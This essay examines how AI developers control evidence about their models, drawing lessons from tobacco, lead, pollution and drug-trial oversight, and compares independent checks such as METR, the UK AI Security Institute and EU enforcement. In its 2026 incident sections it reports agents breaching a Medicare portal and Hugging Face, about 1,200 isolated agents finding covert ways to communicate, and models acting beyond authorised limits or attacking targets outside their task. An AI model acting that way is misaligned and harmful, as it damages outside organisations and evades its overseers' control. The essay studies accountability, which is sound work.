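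## What AI developers control about the evidence on their systems

For about forty years the Kettering Laboratory produced nearly all the data on lead in ordinary people, because nobody outside the industry funded a rival laboratory. AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, control evidence for a simpler reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run most of their models on computers they own or rent, so from the start they hold the records of what the models do. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), these companies have the most complete information about their models' abilities and risks.

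### What only the developer can see

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a model once it is on sale. Anyone can pay to ask it questions. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so researchers can run it themselves. Other evidence usually stays inside the company.

AI developers control access to a model's training data, the text, images and code it learned from. Without that data, an outsider often can't tell whether a model that passes a safety test has learned to behave well or has seen the test before. Developers also use new models internally before they sell them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that got into an Australian government website in June 2026 was an internal one without the usual safeguards.

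Usage logs, which record what people ask a model and what it answers, matter most for detecting rare harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A researcher who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no cases (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90). A company that handles a billion conversations a month would have about 10,000 cases in its logs every month, though someone would have to look for them.

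Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that most companies have to decide to collect data on their products' effects, whereas technology companies collect much of it as part of their normal business. Technology companies are therefore more likely than most to discover a harm, and they can keep what they find private.

Developers also hold their internal test results and incident records. A company can run several versions of a test and publish only one. A paper by Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who describe the paper, knew of no published Facebook research on a measure that had failed. Facebook may have succeeded on its first attempt, but readers had no way to check.

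*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that company researchers concentrate on testing and training models before release, and neglect the effects on users and society afterwards. This emphasis isn't necessarily self-serving, since a developer can prevent more harm before release than after it. But outsiders can't easily study those later effects themselves, because they don't have the developers' usage logs.

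A policy manager at a non-profit, interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business reason to make their models look robust. Company research is still worth considering because it draws on data that nobody else has.

Some secrecy is justified. Usage logs contain people's private conversations, and a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help the next person. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that laboratories should withhold findings like these, but asks for better ways to distinguish them from research that companies are merely hoarding. Outsiders usually can't tell the two apart without seeing the research.

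### Four ways to manage information about risk

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to classify the ways a developer could keep people from learning about a risk. It describes four practices, and the evidence that AI developers have used them is much stronger for some than for others.

Information generation means influencing what research gets done and how. Unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that year that it had not cut corners. If the allegation is true, the schedule limited the evidence on GPT-4o without anyone needing to hide an unwelcome result, because staff had less time to find one.

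Information visibility means controlling who sees a result, inside or outside the company. In the documented example, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia what its agent had done, though nothing published so far shows that the company meant to conceal the incident.

The third practice, shaping perceived credibility, affects how people interpret evidence and how much they trust it. In *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (2025), Jones and Sunderland, who work for a group that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, recount a Reuters investigation of Google. The company required papers on "sensitive topics" to go through its legal, policy and public relations teams. Internal reviewers told researchers on at least three AI papers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light, and a senior manager told researchers on another study to "take great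 care to strike a positive tone". Leaked internal documents support this account. They are good evidence that Google tried to influence how its scientists presented their work, but not that it made them change their data.

Information acknowledgment means avoiding or limiting the recognition of a risk. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model gives "substantial" help to someone building a weapon, but never decides how much help is substantial. Its staff could publish every test result honestly and still report that the model had not crossed the threshold. Developers write their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them, which makes this possible but doesn't show that any developer has done it.

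Even when a company publishes its results, researchers must judge which ones count as statistically significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards used in several studies of Facebook by its owner, Meta, which also develops AI models. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers called a result significant if there was less than a 10 percent probability of getting one at least that strong by chance alone. In a study of the 2020 election, Meta and academic researchers found that people who left Facebook were less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of a result at least that strong by chance was 1.5 percent, which would pass both Meta's 10 percent cutoff and the usual 5 percent one. After a correction for testing many outcomes, it rose to 7.6 percent, and the researchers reported no significant effect.

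The correction was sound practice, because a team that tests twenty outcomes at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm. But the 0.076 would have counted as significant under the standard for benefits. Different people worked on the two studies, so the inconsistency may not have been deliberate.

### Company money in academic research

University researchers are the obvious people to check what developers report, but many of them also take the industry's money. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made the first well-known count of those who do. They named the paper after Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's secret recruitment of scientists to speak about secondhand smoke. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at four leading universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto) for awards or grants from 14 large technology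 companies.

| Professors | Funded by a technology company | Not funded | Unknown | Share funded, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52 percent |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58 percent |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58 percent |

The last figure, which is the one people usually quote, is rather uncertain because 16 of the 49 ethics researchers didn't publish enough about their funding. The share would be 39 percent if none of the 16 had company money and 71 percent if all of them did. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company money than other AI professors, so the count doesn't suggest that companies singled out their likely critics. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral fellowships and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known funding had some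 financial tie.

They argue that a professor who needs grants will tend to choose questions that funders like, whatever the funders intend. They don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, since no lawsuit has exposed internal papers like the tobacco industry's. The count doesn't test their argument, because it doesn't include what the professors concluded.

Abdalla and Abdalla also examined 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten of them (59 percent) had an author with a financial tie to a large technology company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) overstates this finding, citing it as 59 percent of the papers on ethics and society in top AI journals.

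Gnewuch and Ruas did a much larger count of their own, searching the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share of papers that acknowledged it rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year in their data. The fall may mean that companies had started publishing on their own sites instead of at conferences. Public bodies and charities funded about half of the papers published between 2018 and 2022.

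The 11 percent figure for papers is compatible with the 58 percent for professors because the two counts measure different things. A professor counts as funded after one company award at any point in their career, while a paper counts only if its authors thanked a company for supporting that work. Authors also leave out many of their company ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests and found recent ties to technology companies in 42 percent of them. It also compared journal editors' CVs with public records, which contained only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. If AI researchers leave out as much, a count based on acknowledgments will be much too low.

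Company-funded papers also get more attention. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 percent of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Companies may pick the best researchers, or give them computers that others can't afford, so the gap doesn't show that the papers are biased. But in Holman and Bruner's model, the extra influence of company-funded scientists was enough to bias a field.

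Public funding for AI research outside companies is small compared with what the companies spend. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. By 2024, companies were producing 90 percent of notable AI models.

### Limits on staff and outside testers

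A developer's employees can see the evidence, but they have usually signed a confidentiality agreement and need approval to publish. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, helped make this public. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it.

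Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers may not stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities or punish them for doing so. This protection mainly covers employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents. The Act doesn't give employees the right to publish a study against the company's wishes.

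Several former employees have said their companies held back unwelcome findings. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team faced a tension between doing research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four unnamed people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy. The company answered that it had only widened the team's scope. In a memo quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits,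 Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and should build solutions too. Kwon's position would allow OpenAI to publish everything, or to hold a study back until it had something reassuring to publish with it. Nobody has released a suppressed paper that would show which he meant.

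Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 her managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, or to take Google employees' names off it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her after she refused. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. The paper came out the following year anyway, and the dispute drew attention to its argument. Other employees, though, may have concluded that such papers were dangerous to their careers.

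In 2025, four current and former Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children who used its virtual reality headsets, and that its lawyers had told researchers not to collect such data. They gave the US Congress internal documents to support these allegations. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Privacy could explain deleting records about particular children, but it is a less convincing reason not to study whether the headsets were safe for them. The allegations do not concern AI models.

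Outside testers work under a developer's terms of service. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these terms discouraged safety research. Testing a model's safeguards means trying to make it misbehave, which the terms forbid, so a company could suspend a researcher's account for doing this testing. Some developers now promise not to pursue people who report flaws in good faith, but each company decides what its promise covers.

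Social media companies' strict data terms can limit research. X sent some researchers notices to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that data agreements typically require researchers to delete any post the platform itself has removed. This protects users' privacy, but studies of harmful posts will undercount them as a result.

Access by invitation has its own problems. For its studies of the 2020 election, Meta worked with a team of outside academics whose two leaders already had ties to the company. Meta had to approve every experiment, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the published papers did not disclose. The experiments therefore took place on a version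 of Facebook with less harmful content than most people normally saw.

### When developers disclosed incidents in 2026

Australian government papers released in November 2026 document one disclosure almost day by day. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

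| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal (19 June in Australia) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the country's cyber intelligence service and takes the portal offline |
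| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The email came 84 days after the breach. For roughly the first 55, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing what Information Age reports were "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", after other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that its procedures were not good enough.

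The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. Officials first rated the incident as low impact. They worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready, and the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Both sides therefore had reasons to control when the public found out.

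On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models had misbehaved, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that incidents affecting someone outside the company go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". The deadline is six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Delaying a public notice about someone else's website makes sense because criminals could use the notice before the owner has fixed the fault, but that reason doesn't apply to a private warning to the owner.

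Anthropic's record has a similar gap between testing and disclosure. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The announcement came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, though Anthropic may not have known about the breaches for all of that time.

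In both cases, the public learned what had happened from the developer or from a government the developer had told. The victim can sometimes find out before the developer does. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Developers had promised to inform governments about some other kinds of events. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists their voluntary commitments as of July 2025. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. Both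 commitments depend on what a model can do, so a breach like the Australian one would not necessarily have triggered either.

### Unfavourable findings that developers published

Developers have also published much that a company trying to hide risks would have withheld. Much of it appears in system cards, which are developers' own reports on a model's tested abilities and risks. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping people develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers can dispute that judgment only because Anthropic published the finding about uplift.

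In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating had a commercial cost. OpenAI restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The rating may also have helped OpenAI by signaling to investors and governments how powerful the model is, whereas a cigarette company gained nothing comparable by admitting that its product caused cancer.

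OpenAI had planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This decision is harder to see as an advertisement, and it is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff can produce an unwelcome result and that managers will sometimes act on it at considerable expense.

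These examples show that developers publish some unfavourable findings, but they can't show what share, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the tests they ran. Drug regulators had the same problem until drug companies had to register their trials in advance.

The problem is especially clear for claims about AI systems that help build better ones, which could make progress much faster and harder to oversee. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher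 a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

A company might be tempted to overstate its figures to attract investors or to understate them to reassure regulators, and it isn't obvious which is more likely. To recalculate either company's results, an outsider would need its internal records of which people or AI systems did the work.

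## Independent checks on a seller's evidence

An outsider can check a company's evidence only as far as somebody allows. To judge how far that is, it helps to ask who pays, who picks the investigators, who sees the raw data, and who may publish without permission. A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the National Academy of Sciences had public money for its 1970 panel on lead, but its staff left out the scientists most worried about lead.

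### The smoking committee of 1962–1964

In July 1962 Surgeon General Luther Terry let medical charities, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute strike names from his list of candidates. Terry recalled in *The Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health* (1983) that they did not have to give reasons.

The veto turned out to matter little. LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, who had all served on the committee or its staff, wrote in *Clearing the Air* (2024) that the list shrank only from 155 names to 150, and that the tobacco representatives reportedly struck nobody. Peter Hamill, a Public Health Service doctor, then chose the members, subject to approval by Terry and President Kennedy. He wanted at least one man whom the industry side had first proposed, and picked two. A veto over the final ten would have given the companies much more power. They could have struck dozens of eminent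 scientists from the longer list, but that would have been conspicuous, and Hamill would still have chosen from whoever was left.

Terry's other rule, which barred anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, did more harm. It treated a scientist who had reached a conclusion from the evidence much like one who had been paid for an opinion. David Rutstein of Harvard objected that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand, and called the selection "a popularity contest". The committee's first executive director, Herman Kraybill, lost his post before the first meeting because he had told a reporter that the evidence suggested tobacco was a health hazard. Nobody replaced him, and Hamill did both jobs until he went on medical leave, exhausted, about nine months later.

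The government paid for the committee's work, but the members controlled what it published. Terry told his staff not to tell him what the committee was finding, and he first saw the report in its final printed form. When officials tried to shorten the schedule in May 1963, the members threatened to resign together at a press conference, and the officials restored the time.

The committee was weakest on raw data because it could ask the companies for research but couldn't compel them to hand it over. Members and staff reviewed about 7,000 articles. They also had a survey of nearly 1,000 pages, partly funded by the industry, but most of the consultants who examined it judged its conclusions biased, so the committee went back to the original studies. It could not do this with studies the companies had never published. In its report, the committee classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction,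 six months after Brown & Williamson's general counsel had written privately that nicotine was addictive.

The committee answered the main question correctly, and people responded to its report. Cigarette consumption fell 15 percent in the next three months, though only 5 percent for the whole year.

### The Health Effects Institute

The EPA and the vehicle makers spent the late 1970s arguing over whose science to believe. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution from vehicles, and each side typically pays about half of its costs. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on who sits on its board of directors. According to a presentation by the institute, the board then appoints two committees without consulting the EPA or the industry sponsors. One committee chooses research projects by competition, and the other reviews the results, which the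 institute publishes whether they are positive or negative.

A sponsor that dislikes a result can't stop its publication. It could withdraw its funding, but the other sponsor would see why. This arrangement would protect the research much less if the government sponsor wanted the same answers as the industry sponsor.

The institute's hardest test came from two studies of fine particles, specks of soot and sulphate from vehicles and power stations. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six cities and found death rates 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17 percent difference between the most and least polluted of 50 cities. In 1997 the EPA relied on both studies for new air standards. Opponents demanded the raw data, which Harvard had promised participants it would keep confidential. Harvard T.H.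 Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters from an industry-backed group who wore white lab coats and carried signs reading "Harvard, release the data!"

The protesters' employers had an obvious motive, but it was true that nobody outside could check the studies. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange a check that would not break the promise of confidentiality. A panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team got the data, audited a sample of the original records, and then repeated the calculations. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports a relative risk of 1.28 for the six cities, where the Harvard researchers had 1.26, and 1.18 for the larger study, where the original figure was 1.17.

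The team then tested whether other factors could explain the association. Adjusting for income, hospital beds and many other characteristics of each city changed it little. Adjusting for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities weakened the link with fine particles. The institute published these complications along with the confirmation, and its industry sponsors did not review the text beforehand.

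This was about as good as a check can be, but it didn't end the dispute. Groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries had led the effort to discredit the studies, according to Inside Climate News. The demand for public data came back two decades later, and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose raw data were not available. A federal court threw the rule out within weeks.

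The institute has continued to publish results that might be awkward for vehicle makers. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study by Perry Hystad and colleagues, who found that national limits on exhaust had likely reduced harm to newborns. But its rules on data have gaps. The Health Effects Institute's *Data Access Policy* (2025) requires researchers to plan to share their data after publication, but exempts trade secrets. If the data belong to someone else under a confidentiality contract, researchers need only tell people where to ask for them. In a field where companies own nearly all the data, that exception would exempt most of it from sharing.

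### Registering drug trials

Drug companies still pay for most trials of their own drugs and choose who runs them. Registration rules require them to announce each trial publicly before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can tell when a company hasn't reported one.

The FDA sees trials that are never published in a journal. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared its files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles available to doctors, and showed how much evidence was missing from the journals.

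| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51, or 94 percent. The FDA's reviewers, who also had the unpublished trials, counted positive results in 38 of 74, or 51 percent.

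In 2004, editors of several leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered at the start. A 2007 US law made registration mandatory for most drug trials and required many sponsors to post their results within about a year of finishing the trial.

Registration also fixes a trial's main outcome in advance, so a researcher can't measure ten outcomes and then present the one that improved as the main one. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart trials funded by the US government. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials in advance, only 2 did. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, which makes any new drug look less impressive.

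Compliance has been poor. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that of 4,209 trials due to report under the US law, 41 percent had done so on time and 64 percent had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities. The government could have fined offenders more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone. Even sponsors that follow every rule post only summary results, so outsiders usually still can't see the patients' records.

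### Keeping the seller out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary, and openly. The article mainly affects who chooses the investigators and advises the government. It doesn't fund research or give anyone access to company files.

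The effect of Article 5.3 of the WHO tobacco treaty is hard to measure. Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, found 213 scientific events that British American Tobacco or Philip Morris International had attended between 2012 and 2021. Public bodies ran nine of them, which may have broken the article. US agencies ran eight of those nine, and the United States never ratified the treaty. This is weak evidence that governments bound by the treaty were more careful, because the list came from the companies' own websites and a conference is only one way to meet an official.

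A company excluded from a committee can still try to influence it. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, how to judge tobacco products that might be less harmful, and companies could not have a seat on the committee. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) uses internal documents to trace what Philip Morris did next. The company's lawyers telephoned the study's director and learned that companies could probably submit evidence and that the conflict-of-interest rules did not cover peer reviewers. Philip Morris also hired a lobbying firm and had its lawyers compile files on every committee member. One of the peer reviewers was a lawyer from Covington & Burling, which represented the industry.

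The companies were pleased with the final report, but Tan and colleagues accept that the committee might have reached the same conclusions anyway. The committee also had a good reason to talk to the companies, which knew more than anyone else about how their products worked. AI developers have the same advantage with their own products.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. The researchers published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

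METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. As far as is publicly known, METR chose its own investigators, but OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and which dates it could cover. METR could not examine how agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and reasoned. When the investigators pointed out in drafts that this was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To see whether any transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents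 behind well over 95 percent of the relevant traffic. This was a good check because it didn't depend on OpenAI's word.

But they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied.

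OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR kept the right to describe the terms of its access, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions except where the text said so. This statement is useful because readers can't see what was removed but can learn whether the investigators thought it mattered.

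METR also acknowledged a pressure that isn't written into any contract. It depends on good relations with developers and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators again, and it said this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Still, investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be lenient, even if the developer doesn't ask them to be.

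METR thinks investigators of future incidents should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR had most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but it did not have the main model or the training data.

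### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, often before their release. The government funds it and it picks its own staff, so its position on both points is stronger than METR's. But its access depends on agreements with developers, who can refuse future requests.

The institute does publish unwelcome results. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, by tampering with software that others would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The institute published its findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra.

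The European Commission can examine a general-purpose AI model without an invitation from its developer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover these models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market.

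On paper, these are the strongest answers to the four questions that anyone has obtained for AI. But the Commission must still protect trade secrets, so the public may not see the evidence it receives. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and may not cover one that a developer uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Finally, the power to fine has little effect if nobody uses it, as the drug trials showed.

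### Embedded evaluators and auditors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see records as they accumulate, whereas METR had to ask for them weeks after the event. That would be a gain on the third question, but it would not settle the others, because a developer might still choose the evaluators, pay them and edit what they publish. Either company can also withdraw its promise.

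The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, provides for an external auditor as well as internal controls and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of large developers, but only from 2028, so there is no record yet to judge it by.

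Companies usually hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this matters. Factories there hired the firms that checked their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

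Experts still disagree about how to measure what an AI model might do, whereas an inspector can recheck chimney smoke with a second instrument. If anything, this makes the choice of auditor more important for AI, because an auditor friendly to the developer has more room for judgement. Audits in Illinois or under the accord would be much more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned the auditor.

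Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who would audit AI developers. SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, which would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. If developers could choose among several bodies, those bodies would have a reason to compete by being lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct and limits on conflicts of interest. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

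### Protecting outside testers

Researchers who test a model without the developer's agreement risk having their accounts suspended under its terms of service. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical safe harbour to protect them. Under the legal part, companies would commit not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow rules on reporting their findings, such as notifying the company before they publish a dangerous flaw. The technical part would protect researchers' accounts. A company's automatic systems can't easily tell a researcher who asks for bomb-making instructions from a criminal, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers could appeal.

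The proposal does well on money, choice of investigators and publication, because the developer would control none of them. Developers could adopt it voluntarily, but a law would be stronger, since a company can rewrite its own terms whenever a researcher becomes inconvenient. The proposal does less well on data, because a tester with a protected account still sees only a model's answers. Such a tester would have learned nothing about the Hugging Face attack, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

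### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the investigators | Who sees the raw data | Who may publish without permission | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking committee, 1962–1964 | US government | Public Health Service, after outside groups could strike names | The committee, except for what companies withheld | The committee | Government decision |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers, about half each | The institute's own committees | Its research teams, and later others, with exceptions | The institute | Voluntary agreement |
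| Drug trial registration | Usually the seller | Usually the seller | The seller and regulators; the public gets summaries | The seller, which must post many results | Law |
| Article 5.3 | Not covered | Governments, guarding against industry influence | Not covered | Not covered | Treaty |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, with free model access from OpenAI | METR, once OpenAI had agreed | METR, for records OpenAI supplied | Nobody outside OpenAI, for non-public information | Voluntary agreement |
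| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | The institute | The institute, as far as developers agree | The institute, within its agreements | Voluntary access |
| European Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, on demand | The Commission, except for trade secrets | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on each developer's terms | Depends on the terms | The evaluators, as far as the terms allow | Depends on the terms | Promise |
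| External audits, if run like ordinary company audits | The developer | The developer | The auditor | Usually nobody but the developer | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028; a promise in the White House accord |
| Safe harbour for testers | The testers or their funders | The testers | Nobody outside the developer | The testers, after giving notice of dangerous flaws | Proposal |

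## Whether AI developers resemble the earlier industries

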